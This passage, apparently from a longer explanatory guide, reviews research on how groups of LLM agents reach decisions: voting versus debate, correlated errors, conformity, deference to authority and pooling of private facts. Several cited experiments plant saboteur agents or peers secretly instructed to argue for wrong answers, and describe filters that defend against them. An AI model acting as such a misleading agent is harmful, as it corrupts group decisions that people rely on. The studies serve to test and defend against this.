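The voting column leaves out approval voting, and the reading scores measure overlap with the reference answer. The judge ran on the same model as the agents and could write a new answer. It did best on the multi-step questions but came last on expert science, so the thesis's results give no general reason to prefer a judge. The single agent beat all three kinds of group on five of the seven tests. On mathematics, the groups that voted scored less than half as much as the single agent.

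Reading comprehension, where some questions have no answer in the text, is the only area with a large gap between voting and consensus for both models. With the smaller model, the one Kaesberg and colleagues analyse in detail, consensus did better on the unanswerable questions and voting on the rest. A group that needs several members to confirm an answer may be more willing to conclude that there isn't one. The better rule for a firm would then depend on whether a wrong answer is worse than a missing one.

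Approval voting failed because the agents tended to approve every answer, which produced ties. On the broad-knowledge test with the smaller model, 59% of discussions ended without a decision, which made the rule unusable.

Kaesberg and colleagues also varied the discussion itself, using the smaller model and the multi-step questions. Extra rounds before the vote slightly lowered accuracy, and extra agents slightly raised it. Accuracy rose by 3.3 points when every agent had to draft an answer before reading anyone else's. It rose by 7.4 points when the agents saw only each other's solutions from the previous round and could not talk in between. The value of a group may therefore lie mostly in its independent answers.

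### Does debate add anything to a vote?

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with a simple majority vote. Five copies of a model answered questions from seven benchmarks, and the researchers took a majority vote on the initial answers. The agents then debated for two, three or five rounds and voted again. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, the immediate vote 76.9%, and the best form of debate 73.8%. With Llama 3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%.

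Much of the difference with Qwen comes from arithmetic. A single agent got 81% of those problems right and the immediate vote got 99%, but a vote after two rounds of debate in which every agent read all the others' responses got 76%. On the other six benchmarks together, that form of debate and the immediate vote both scored about 73%. Debate was slightly better on common-sense questions. These results give little reason to spend extra compute on debate, though they don't show that it usually does harm. A partial test with a 32-billion-parameter model gave similar results, with 94.3% for the vote on school mathematics and 94.0% for the best debate.

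Choi and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of how beliefs change. Each agent keeps a count for every possible answer. If its count for the correct answer is α and its total is S, its belief in the correct answer is p = α/S, and it gives that answer with probability p. The agent then reads n answers, its own among them, and adds one to the matching count for each. Suppose the agents it reads also have an average belief of p. The expected number of correct answers among the n is then np, and the agent's expected new belief is

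(α + np)/(S + n) = (Sp + np)/(S + n) = p

After an agent reads a round of answers, its expected belief in the correct answer is the same as before. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. For example, an agent with 6 of its 10 counts on the correct answer reads five answers, of which three are correct on average, so its expected belief is 9/15, still 60%. Its actual belief rises to 73% if all five answers are correct and falls to 40% if none are.

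Voting before the debate can improve accuracy because independent errors partly cancel out. If five agents each have a 60% chance of being right, and wrong agents all choose the same alternative, the majority is right 68% of the time. If the agents first debate until they all give the same answer, then by the theorem each still has a 60% chance of being right, and so does the group. The debate has removed the benefit of having five agents, which is roughly what happened to Qwen in arithmetic. Voting also helps only when the correct answer is the one each agent is most likely to give, and majorities go wrong when it is not.

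The theorem depends on strong assumptions. One is that an agent's belief matches the average belief of the agents it reads, which is reasonable for copies of one model that all read each other. (An extension covers mixed groups by tracking a group-wide average.) The more important assumption is that agents only count answers, so a careful proof has the same influence as a bare guess, and no agent is better than chance at telling a good argument from a bad one. If agents can recognise good reasoning, even imperfectly, the expected belief can rise.

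Several groups have tried to make debate improve agents' answers. Choi and colleagues had agents keep or copy answers that matched the previous round's majority. With all agents connected, the best version of this method raised debate's score to 76.3%, just below that of an immediate vote. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that debate improves beliefs on average if agents give more weight to confident answers and those answers are more likely to be right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) reaches a similar result for agents that have learned to criticise answers accurately. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares the martingale result with a rival theory from Hu and colleagues, who treat debate as inference about a hidden concept and prove that it beats a majority vote under certain conditions. The theories make different assumptions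 about what an agent learns from another's message, so choosing between them requires experiments.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues ran such an experiment in *When Debate Helps* (October 2026), the most recent reply to Choi and colleagues. They argue that debate helps only if at least one agent has the correct answer when the majority is wrong, and the group has some way to recognise it. Suppose that a vote gets 70 of 100 questions right, and that on 15 of the other 30 at least one agent has the correct answer. If debate recovers six of those 15, finds one answer that nobody had at the start, and changes four of the original 70 to wrong answers, the group finishes with 73. Debate beats the vote only when it gains more correct answers than it loses.

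Zhao and colleagues tested the assumption that agents respond only to the number of supporters an answer has. They kept the question and the candidate answers fixed and changed only the messages that one agent received. These messages contained correct or incorrect reasoning, matched in length and with the stated answers removed. The correct reasoning moved the agent further towards the right answer than the incorrect reasoning did, with both models and on both sets of questions they tried, which conflicts with the assumption.

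The effect on final scores is smaller and less certain. With Qwen3-4B and equal computing budgets, ordinary debate averaged 74.8% across eight tests, against 71.6% for a vote over 20 separate answers. About four fifths of that advantage comes from one set of 60 questions on morality. With OLMo-3-7B, debate led by 1.9 points. The older Qwen2.5-3B gained almost nothing from debate, as the martingale theory predicts. Zhao and colleagues write that their results do not show that debate is better than voting in general.

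All of these models are small. Stronger ones may judge arguments better, but they may also need less help from debate. For now, a reasonable procedure is to collect independent answers, take a vote, and reserve debate for cases where the agents disagree and something in their answers can be checked, such as a calculation or a clause in the lease.

### Do agents reach agreement at all?

Every rule so far assumes that the group reaches a decision. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested this assumption with about the easiest agreement task possible. Each agent received a random number between 0 and 50, and the group had to agree on one of those numbers. No agent had a reason to prefer one number over another. In every round, each agent sent all the others a number and a short justification, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds of the agents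 voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

Without any saboteur, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement, meaning that all the agents held the same number and one of them had started with it. Groups of four reached valid agreement in 46.6% of runs and groups of 16 in 33.3%. In most failed runs, the agents kept exchanging numbers until time ran out. They rarely stopped on an invalid result.

The instructions also affected agreement. With Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models, valid agreement fell from 75.4% to 59.1% when the instructions mentioned that saboteurs might be present, although none were. Warned groups also took about twice as long to agree. A firm that warns its agents about each other may therefore slow them down even when none of them is a saboteur.

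Berdoz and colleagues tested only Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and their results differed widely, at 15.8% and 67.4%. Much stronger models are now in wide use, so the 41.6% average is a poor guide to how often a current system would fail. The more lasting point is that the task never needed a language model, because a program could collect the starting numbers, pick the lowest and send it to everyone, and the group would agree in a single round.

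### How many saboteurs can a group tolerate?

A Byzantine agent is a group member that may send arbitrary or misleading messages, through malice or a fault. The name comes from a puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan while some of them are traitors. Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in 1980 that a group with B Byzantine members can guarantee agreement only if it has at least 3B + 1 members in total. For example, a group with two Byzantine members needs at least seven members.

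Three agents are too few to tolerate one unreliable member, because that member can tell the others different things. Suppose the lease agent has to announce a moving date to the rent agent and the commute agent. The rent agent hears "May" from the lease agent, but the commute agent reports hearing "June". The rent agent can't tell whether the lease agent gave two different dates or the commute agent is lying, because it would receive the same messages in both cases. If a fourth agent also reports what it heard, and only one member is unreliable, the agents can use the date that most reports give. Fewer agents are needed if they sign their messages with signatures that nobody can forge, since an agent can then prove what another one told it.

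The condition guarantees only that a working procedure exists, and agents left to themselves may not find or follow it. In a second experiment, Berdoz and colleagues added between one and four saboteurs to eight honest agents running on Qwen3-14B. Even one saboteur made agreement collapse, although the group then had nine members and the theory requires only four to tolerate one saboteur. The saboteurs also had to send everyone the same message, so they could not use the trick with the two dates. They rarely got the group to accept a bad number, and mostly prevented it from reaching agreement at all.

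Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested whether the classical procedures would help. Fifteen honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B had to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50 while a growing number of saboteurs tried to prevent it. With 15 honest agents, the 3B + 1 condition allows up to seven saboteurs. Without the classical procedures, the agents often failed with fewer than seven. In one set of ten trials with two saboteurs, they agreed once.

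The researchers then put an ordinary program between the agents. Before an agent saw the latest numbers, the program discarded the B lowest and the B highest. Suppose seven agents report desk counts of 5, 38, 40, 40, 41, 42 and 500, and up to two agents may be unreliable (B = 2). The program removes 5, 38, 42 and 500, and each agent sees only 40, 40 and 41. With this filter, agreement rose to about 100%.

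The filter also helped in ten trials without a saboteur, where agreement rose from 60% to 100% when the program trimmed six numbers from each end. Part of the benefit therefore comes from showing the agents a narrower range, which makes it easier for them to converge. This is useful because a firm rarely knows how many of its agents are unreliable and can set the filter for more than it expects.

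Anand and Pappas make only limited claims about what the filter can withstand. Their saboteurs pushed towards the extremes, which the filter removes, but a cleverer saboteur could propose numbers within the honest range. In a different network, where agents heard only from some of the others, the honest agents already agreed fairly reliably without the filter, and it added little. The filter also needs values that a program can sort, so it could work on desk counts but not on nine written plans for an office move.

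### Leaving agreement to ordinary code

These results favour having agents propose and argue while a conventional program collects the ballots, applies the rule and announces the result. The program counts correctly every time and stops at the deadline. It also leaves a record that a person can check without reading the agents' conversation.

Engineers cannot simply reuse the protocols that keep ordinary databases consistent, because these guarantee that machines agree on a value without considering whether the value is good. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three agents have to continue a sequence of prime numbers. Two answer 17 and one answers 13, which is correct. After they exchange their reasoning, one of the two switches to 13, which then has the majority. Standard protocols such as Paxos and Raft would have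 settled on 17, because they treat a value as final once a majority has accepted it.

Ruan and colleagues built Aegean, a coordinator that accepts an answer only after it has kept enough support over successive rounds. Aegean then cancels the agents that are still working. This saves time because the slowest model in a group can take far longer than the fastest. On competition mathematics, the slowest averaged 371 seconds per round and the fastest averaged 6. Aegean cut the average waiting time by a factor of 1.2 to 20, depending on the test and the comparison method, and accuracy stayed within 2.5%.

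Aegean's guarantees assume that an agent that reads several solutions can match the best of them, which is nearly the opposite of the assumption behind the martingale theorem. In Ruan and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1-8B rose from 43% to 79% on general knowledge after seeing other agents' answers, while the stronger DeepSeek-R1 went from 62% to 63%. Llama's gain is not good evidence that it can judge an argument, because a weak agent can improve a lot by copying a better one. The guarantees also cover only agents that crash or stop replying, not agents that send misleading answers.

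A program can count votes for A, B and C, but it cannot easily tell whether free-text proposals such as "move nearby in May" and "take the Mill Street office before summer" describe the same plan. Somebody has to turn the proposals into a fixed list before the vote. If an agent does this, it can influence the outcome by how it merges and words the options, so a person or a second agent should compare the list with the original proposals before voting starts.

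## Why do groups of agents agree on wrong answers?

Suppose five agents read the firm's lease and all report that it ends on 30 June, when it actually renews for three years unless the firm gives notice. Each agent may have misread the renewal clause independently, or one may have misread it and then persuaded the others, some of which had the right answer at first. The final reports would look the same, so the firm can tell which happened only if it kept the answer each agent gave before reading anyone else's. The difference matters because a remedy for one cause may not help with the other.

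### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual argument for asking several agents rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. A question has two possible answers, and each of n voters has the same probability p of choosing the right one, independently of the rest. If n is odd, the majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, added up over every k greater than n/2

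Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. As the group grows, P approaches 1 if p is above one half and 0 if p is below one half, so a large group is almost certain to be wrong when p is below one half.

If five independent agents are each right 70% of the time, exactly three are right in 30.9% of cases, exactly four in 36.0%, and all five in 16.8%. The majority is therefore right 83.7% of the time, 13.7 percentage points more often than a single agent.

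Now suppose that in 60% of cases a shared cause makes all five agents give the same answer. They might run on one model that always reads a certain kind of clause the same way. In those cases the group is right 70% of the time, just as a single agent is, so the vote adds nothing. In the other 40% they answer independently. Overall, the majority is right in 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 83.7% = 75.5% of cases, and the gain from four extra agents shrinks to 5.5 percentage points.

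Adding agents cannot recover the rest. Even a very large group would be wrong in 0.6 × 30% = 18% of cases, because the shared cause misleads every member at once. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that as a group grows, the majority's error rate approaches the probability that a shared cause leaves members more likely to be wrong than right. If shared causes only make questions harder, without pushing p below one half, the majority still converges on the right answer as the group grows, but more slowly.

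Researchers often summarize this as an effective number of voters, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between two agents' correctness, from 0 for independent agents to 1 for agents that are always right or wrong together. In the example, ρ is 0.6, so the five agents count as about 1.5. Even when ρ is only 0.1, a thousand agents count as about ten. The effective number describes how much a group's vote share varies from question to question, so it helps in judging the value of adding another voter but does not give the group's accuracy.

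### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models, using answers from two public leaderboards. The researchers counted how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
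|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The chance figures assume that a model which doesn't know the answer picks among the wrong options at random. Agreement can easily exceed these figures because some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract people too. Mistakes in the answer key also inflate the agreement. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. Every model chose the same option on one of these questions, and 36 of the 37 did on six more, partly because the test was flawed. But the reason the mistakes match hardly matters to a firm that relies on a vote, since a badly worded clause that misleads every agent does as much damage as a gap in their training data.

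Shared errors can cancel almost all the benefit of a vote. *Unanimously Bullish* (November 2026) compared trading calls that Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made on the same shares on the same days. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as a single model. If their errors had been independent, it would have been right 64.9% of the time. The correlation between the models was 0.96, which made the three equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Share prices are an unfavourable test because one unexpected market move can make every optimistic call wrong on the same day, so the result should not be assumed to hold for tasks such as reading a lease.

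### Do mixed models help?

Giving the agents different models removes some of their shared errors. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, Kim, Garg and colleagues found that two models from the same company matched on their mistakes 6.6 percentage points more often than comparable pairs from different companies, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points. But most of the agreement remained even when models came from different companies and had different architectures.

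More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies. On HELM, having the same developer added only 2.2 points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added about 5.5. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, had no publicly stated connection but gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time. The models a firm would most like to combine may therefore add the least to each other. These models are all old now, but the trading result suggests that the problem remains, at least for one kind of task.

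Adding weaker models to a group can also make its answers worse. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models judge other models' output and found that together they were worth about two independent votes. The best judge did better alone than the whole panel, because weaker judges with overlapping errors outvoted it. Established methods for combining the votes did not close the gap.

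Reviewers have the same problem. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted their wrong answers wherever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was often stronger for models from the same company. A Claude agent checking another Claude agent's reading of the lease will probably miss some errors for this reason.

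Giving agents different evidence may help more than using different models. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used a single model to classify speakers at city council meetings but presented the material to it in three ways. Between 24% and 30% of each method's errors were shared with neither of the others, and the majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any single method. The office firm could similarly have one agent read the lease, a second read the letters that accompanied the last renewal, and a third read the landlord's invoices. Only one agent would then read a misleading clause directly.

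### How peers change an agent's answer

Agents that start with different answers can still end up with the same wrong one through conformity, the tendency to move towards the answer most others give, whatever the evidence. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch showed this tendency in people, who often went along with a group that was plainly wrong.

*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) adapted his design. One agent made a final decision after reading answers and short justifications from five peers. Zero to five of the peers had secret instructions to argue for a particular wrong answer, and the rest tried to answer correctly. The table shows the deciding agent's accuracy on questions about people of different ethnic backgrounds. The text contained the answer to the "clear" questions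 but not to the "unclear" ones, for which the correct response was that nobody could tell.

| Deciding model and question type | 0 misleading peers | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, unclear | 99.0% | 98.7% | 88.2% | 47.4% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4o, clear | 99.2% | 97.5% | 79.2% | 59.7% | 51.6% |
| o4-mini, unclear | 99.0% | 98.6% | 66.8% | 54.7% | 27.8% |
| o4-mini, clear | 99.5% | 98.8% | 88.4% | 82.6% | 71.7% |

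GPT-4o and o4-mini both resisted two misleading peers but gave in to three or more. The peers always ran on GPT-4o. o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, resisted better than GPT-4o when the text contained the answer. On the unclear questions, it did little better than GPT-4o, and with three misleading peers it did worse.

These numbers probably overstate the problem. The deciding agent had instructions to choose "based on the responses generated by other agents", so an agent that followed the majority was partly following its prompt. The models are also from 2024 and 2025. The experiment supplied a false majority, so it measured how agents respond to one, not how often one forms.

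The length of a peer's message mattered as well as the number of peers. A lone misleading peer that wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence cut Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy by roughly ten points on the clear questions. Peers from the same model family were sometimes more persuasive too. Gemma 3 12B scored 76.3% on the social questions against three misleading copies of itself and 85.6% against three misleading GPT-4o agents. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) also found that conformity depends on which agents form the majority as well as on what they say. Mixing models might therefore reduce conformity as well as shared errors, although Qwen2.5-7B did worse on the social questions against GPT-4o peers than against peers from its own family.

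Newer models still conform, although more selectively. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (October 2026) found conformity in every frontier model it tested. The models moved readily towards answers close to their own but hardly at all towards distant ones, and ten peers were often no more influential than five. An agent that has counted 40 desks might reject a claim of 500 but still drift to 60 through a series of small, plausible corrections. A firm that tests its agents only with absurd claims could miss this drift.

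### Majorities and titles that outweigh better evidence

In Ko and colleagues' setup, the deciding agent had peers of equal standing. In many real groups, some members have better evidence than others, and whoever writes the conclusion has to notice which members those are.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this with a false news story. Seven agents searched popular outlets, where the story had many views and shares, and three searched specialist sources, which carried the correction. A summary agent, instructed to weigh the evidence and decide, read their reports over five rounds. It finally called the story true in six of ten runs. The set-up favoured this result because the seven agents based their confidence on popularity.

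A second experiment varied which side had the majority, and the moderator usually switched to the majority's answer whether it was right or wrong. The agents had to choose a remedy for a phone that overheated. Analysts who had read customer reviews wanted to slow the processor down, while software engineers had found a bug and wanted to patch it, which was the correct remedy. With seven analysts and three engineers, a moderator that initially favoured the patch switched to the wrong remedy in all four runs. With three analysts and seven engineers, a moderator that initially favoured the wrong remedy switched to the patch in three of four runs.

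An agent's perceived seniority can have the same effect as a majority. In Huang and colleagues' clinical experiment, five agents handled a case one after another. The second applied the written treatment guidelines and recommended the correct plan. The third played a senior clinician who distrusted "paper data" and recommended a worse one. The fourth checked for errors such as allergies and wrong doses, and the fifth wrote the final plan. With no mention of the clinician's standing, the final plan was correct in all ten runs. When the prompts for the last two agents called the clinician highly experienced, the final plan was wrong in all ten, even though the same prompts warned that authorities can be mistaken.

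The experiment shows that a few words about an agent's seniority can make a check fail, but not that agents always defer to authority. Ten identical outcomes under one prompt amount to little more than one observation. The checking agent's job, which was to look for procedural errors and not to reopen the choice of treatment, may also have contributed. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found a similar weakness in a different setting, where authority labels made models more likely to choose the endorsed answer whether it was right or wrong. The study recommends giving an agent extra weight only for a record of accuracy on similar tasks.

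### Suppressed minorities in medical panels

Huang and colleagues arranged for a minority to be right. *MedAgentAudit* (Gu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examined how often this happens when no one arranges it, using panels of medical agents built with six published frameworks. The panels answered questions from six sets, ranging from licensing exams to X-ray images.

The first version of the study covered 3,600 cases, with DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-VL as the models. It reported that a correct minority gave way to an incorrect majority in 24% to 38% of cases, depending on the framework. That range is almost certainly too high, because the audit had no category for panels that agreed from the start. It sorted each case into one of four patterns, and all four required an initial majority and minority. On the hardest questions, the ColaCare framework gave a wrong answer in 83% of cases, and the audit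 classed 82% of cases as a correct minority giving way. Nearly every failure was put in that category, presumably including many in which no agent ever had the right answer.

A revised version covers 14,400 cases and adds newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash. Correct minorities were suppressed in 5.11% of cases. The rate was higher, at 17% to 19%, when panels decided in their second or third round. Part of that increase is probably due to selection, because several frameworks hold further rounds only if the agents still disagree. Deference to authority was much more common than suppression, at 28.8%. Gemini-3-Flash audited the panels, including those that ran on Gemini-3-Flash. The researchers compared its judgements with human ones, but it could still have missed errors that it shared with the panels.

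The study also gives a rough idea of which cause matters more. Annotators attributed 19.7% of the failures in the first version to a flaw in the underlying model that led the agents to the same mistake, and 5.9% to the suppression of a correct minority. In 68.6% of the successes, every agent had been right from the beginning. We would expect this pattern from panels whose members all run on one model. Their members tend to give the same answer, whether right or wrong, so better discussion rules would have changed few of the results.

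### Remedies for conformity

Having agents answer before they see each other's answers modestly raised accuracy in Kaesberg and colleagues' tests, but agents may still change their answers afterward. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026), 23 open-weight models first answered alone and then learned that several peers all agreed on a different answer. When the peers were wrong, the models abandoned 22.8% of their correct answers to multiple-choice questions and 71.0% to factual questions without answer options. Several of the medical frameworks also begin with independent answers, and correct minorities still lost. Independent answers don't help when agents share a mistake from the start. They are most useful if the group votes on them directly, or if a program keeps them so that someone can see which agents changed position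 and ask why.

Another approach is to make agents more stubborn, for example by changing their instructions. The same study tested six such methods and found essentially the same trade-off in all of them. The better a model resisted peers who were wrong, the less it learned from peers who were right. An agent that never yields loses the benefit of correction, which is one of the main reasons to have a group. Reasoning before answering partly avoids this trade-off. According to a summary in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), it improved both abilities on questions that a model could work out for itself, but the trade-off remained for questions about expert science and plain facts.

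How open agents should be to their peers' answers depends on how often those peers are right. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* found that peer agreement on a wrong answer damaged right answers more than agreement on a right answer repaired wrong ones. A group whose members are usually right can still gain from listening to one another, because helpful corrections come up more often than harmful ones. Listening harms a group in which most agents use a weak model.

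A dissenting agent can help a lot when it is right. On Ko and colleagues' unclear questions, replacing one of five misleading peers with an honest one raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 23.7% to 47.4%, and o4-mini's from 27.8% to 54.7%. The swap also removed a misleading peer, so the dissent may account for only part of the gain. Some designers appoint an agent to oppose the majority, and such an agent will sometimes argue against the truth. With one misleading peer among five, GPT-4o lost less than half a point on either clear or unclear questions, but Qwen2.5-7B lost about five points on the clear ones. Dissent can also be too weak to matter, as it was for the three agents with the correct news report. Huang and colleagues suggest requiring a minority report that preserves the losing side's evidence, but they did not test one.

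The evidence for shorter histories is less direct. In Kaesberg and colleagues' study, agents did better when they saw only each other's latest solutions, but that change also stopped them from talking between rounds, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a shorter history. Ending a discussion early also leaves more disagreements unaddressed. In the first version of the medical study, panels had not addressed 66.1% of their important disagreements after one round, compared with 31.0% after three.

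Having agents check the evidence behind an answer is more promising than counting its supporters. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* advises treating each peer's answer as a claim and testing it against the source whenever answers differ. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) has a system examine the agents' reasoning and reports better results than either a vote or a model acting as judge. For the lease, the firm would ask every agent to quote the clause it relied on. An agent that merely followed the others will have no clause to quote. If all five quote the same clause and misread it the same way, the firm needs a reader who doesn't share their mistake, such as its lawyer.

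## Do groups of agents use what their members know?

Agents that all read the same document, such as a lease, can check each other's reading. Specialised agents usually read different material, so one of them may hold a fact that would change the decision and that the others can't look up. In that case, the group has the information it needs to reach the right answer, but someone has to combine it.

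### The hidden-profile task

In a hidden profile task, the facts that every member knows favour a wrong option, and the group can identify the right one only by pooling the facts that members hold privately. The psychologists Stasser and Titus introduced the design in 1985 to study groups of people. Li, Naito and Shirado adapted it into HiddenBench, a test for language-model agents, in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (ICML 2026).

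In one of the tasks, four agents must decide where to evacuate a village. They can cross a bridge to West City, drive through a tunnel to East Town, or go up to North Hill by a driveway or on foot. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies, East Town offers shelter and volunteers, and North Hill has only a school without privacy. They also know that a mudslide has blocked the hill's walking trails. Based on these facts, the hill looks like the worst choice.

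Each agent also knows one thing that the others do not:

| Agent | Private fact |
|---|---|
| 1 | The river is just below the bridge |
| 2 | A dam upstream is about to release water |
| 3 | A supply truck was heading for the tunnel |
| 4 | A massive fire has blocked the supply truck |

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel. That leaves the hill, whose driveway is clear. No single fact is enough, and the agent that knows about the river might take that as good news, since the bridge is still above water. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

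HiddenBench compares a group whose members each have only some of the facts with a single agent that has all of them, so the difficulty of the questions cannot explain a low group score. GPT-4.1 wrote 200 candidate tasks, and Li and colleagues kept the 57 that GPT-4.1 agents usually solved with all the facts but rarely solved with only their own share. They added three tasks of their own and five from psychology experiments, for a total of 65.

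Across 15 models, agents chose the right option 30.1% of the time after discussing a task in which the facts were split among them. Single agents given all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best in a group, at 67.1%, while GPT-5-Nano did not improve with discussion. Larger models and better individual reasoning did not reliably make groups better.

The 50-point gap between the two conditions is more informative than the 30.1% figure, and it is too large to attribute to the choice of tasks. The 30.1% is not an estimate of how often working groups fail, because every task is designed to mislead and the agents were told to keep each message to one or two sentences.

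### How people compare

Li and colleagues also recruited 96 people to work on three pilot tasks in groups of four. Each group had 15 minutes to talk in a chat, and its members earned money for a correct answer.

| Group | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Groups of people also failed at this, as psychologists have found for decades. But for people, discussion closed about 54% of the gap between the first and last columns, compared with 31% for GPT-4.1. People were worse than the model at solving the tasks with full information but better at pooling what they had. Three tasks and 24 groups are too few to conclude much more.

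Larger groups of agents generally did worse. GPT-4.1 scored 51.4% in groups of three, 32.1% in groups of four, 18.0% in groups of five, 28.3% in groups of six and 2.3% in groups of seven. Each size had its own tasks, with only five for the three largest sizes, so some of the variation must come from differences between tasks. A decline is still to be expected, because each extra member holds another fact that must be shared.

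### Getting the facts onto the table

The agents can reason with the facts but fail because they don't share them. When Li and colleagues attached everything an agent knew to its first message, GPT-4.1's accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini-2.5-Flash's rose from 17.3% to 98.2%. Instructing the agents to share all information was much less effective. With that instruction, GPT-4.1 scored 46.7% on the pilot tasks, about twice its usual score there.

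A simple protocol did better without telling the agents that their facts differed. In each of two rounds, every agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives one reason why the current favourite might be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and what remains uncertain, and votes. In the evacuation, an agent that favours the bridge would have to name something that could go wrong with it, which would give the agent that knows about the dam a reason to speak.

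With this protocol, GPT-4.1 reached 80.0% on the 18 tasks, Gemini-2.5-Flash 72.7% and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite 74.3%. GPT-4.1 gained about 76 points from a starting score of 3.7%, which is surprisingly low for a mostly random sample, given that the model averaged 32.1% on all the four-agent tasks. A typical gain is therefore probably smaller, though still large. The tasks also suit the protocol, because each agent has only a handful of facts and can disclose most of them in two rounds, which an agent that has read a 100-page contract could not do.

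Instructing one agent to disagree is less dependable. On the pilot tasks, it raised the scores of GPT-4.1's groups from 23.3% to 49.2% but cut those of Gemini-2.5-Flash's groups from 88.9% to 30.6%. Gemini's groups were already sharing their facts well, and the dissenter interfered with this.

Agents may also have doubts that they keep to themselves. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) tests this on HiddenBench and on a simulated hiring panel by asking each member for a private recommendation as well as a public one. The paper reports that groups gain less from discussion when members hold back their disagreement. A firm can easily ask its agents for the same private answer, and if an agent's two answers differ, that is a good reason to hear from it again.

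### Facts work better than conclusions

The newest results show that current models can still fail at these tasks, and that success depends mostly on what the agents send each other. He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, ran HiddenBench in November 2026 with groups of four Qwen3.8-27B agents. They counted the tokens used (the small units of text that models read and write) and expressed the count as the number of separate agents that could run on that many tokens.

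| What the agents exchanged | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Messages on a shared board | 36.9% | 8.6 |
| Answers and reasons, two rounds | 68.8% | 8.8 |
| Answers and reasons, three rounds, with a hint that facts are split | 84.1% | 11.1 |
| Only their own private facts | 95.9% | 6.2 |

Forwarding facts was the most accurate of these methods and used the fewest resources. It scored slightly higher than a single agent with all the facts and the same budget, which reached 94.2%. Picking the best answer from six agents that didn't communicate would have yielded only about 65%, so the gain came from the exchange rather than from extra attempts.

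He and colleagues explain that an ordinary message gives a conclusion drawn from only some of the facts, and the agent reading it adopts that conclusion instead of learning the fact it lacks. In the evacuation, the first agent might write "the bridge is usable, let's take it". The second agent knows about the dam but never learns how high the river is, so it cannot tell that the bridge is about to flood. Adding arguments did some harm even when agents could see every member's facts. Accuracy was 88.1% in that setup, and in one discussion an argument misled an agent that had all the facts.

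Fact forwarding was easier in the experiment than it would be for groups doing real work, because the experiment had already separated each agent's private facts from the shared ones. An agent in a firm can list what it alone has read, but it may not know which parts the others need.

The same experiments tested whether agents would appoint a collector on their own. Each agent could read only one message, but could give this allowance to another agent. In about a third of the runs, one Qwen3.8-27B agent gathered enough allowances to read everything, and average accuracy rose from 49.6% to 67.7%. But the agents did a lot of negotiating and waiting, and a group with a collector chosen in advance reached 86.3% at about half the cost. Qwen3.8-27B was the only one of six models tested whose agents often formed a collector, so a designer should not count on this happening.

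### Consilience

In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) describe a controller meant to draw out facts without knowing in advance which ones are private. After every message, it decides what the group needs next and who should provide it. They tested it on HiddenBench with 12 models in August 2026.

After each message, every agent reports how likely it thinks each option is. The controller then estimates the group's uncertainty, how much its members disagree, how long the discussion has run, whether the last message added new evidence or repeated old information, and whether the group is growing confident without good reason. Based on these estimates, it asks an agent to challenge the leading option, explain a disagreement, supply a new fact, or contribute if it has said little. Requests about disagreement go to the agent whose beliefs differ most from the group's, and requests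 for evidence go to the agent that has spoken least. At the end, the agents vote.

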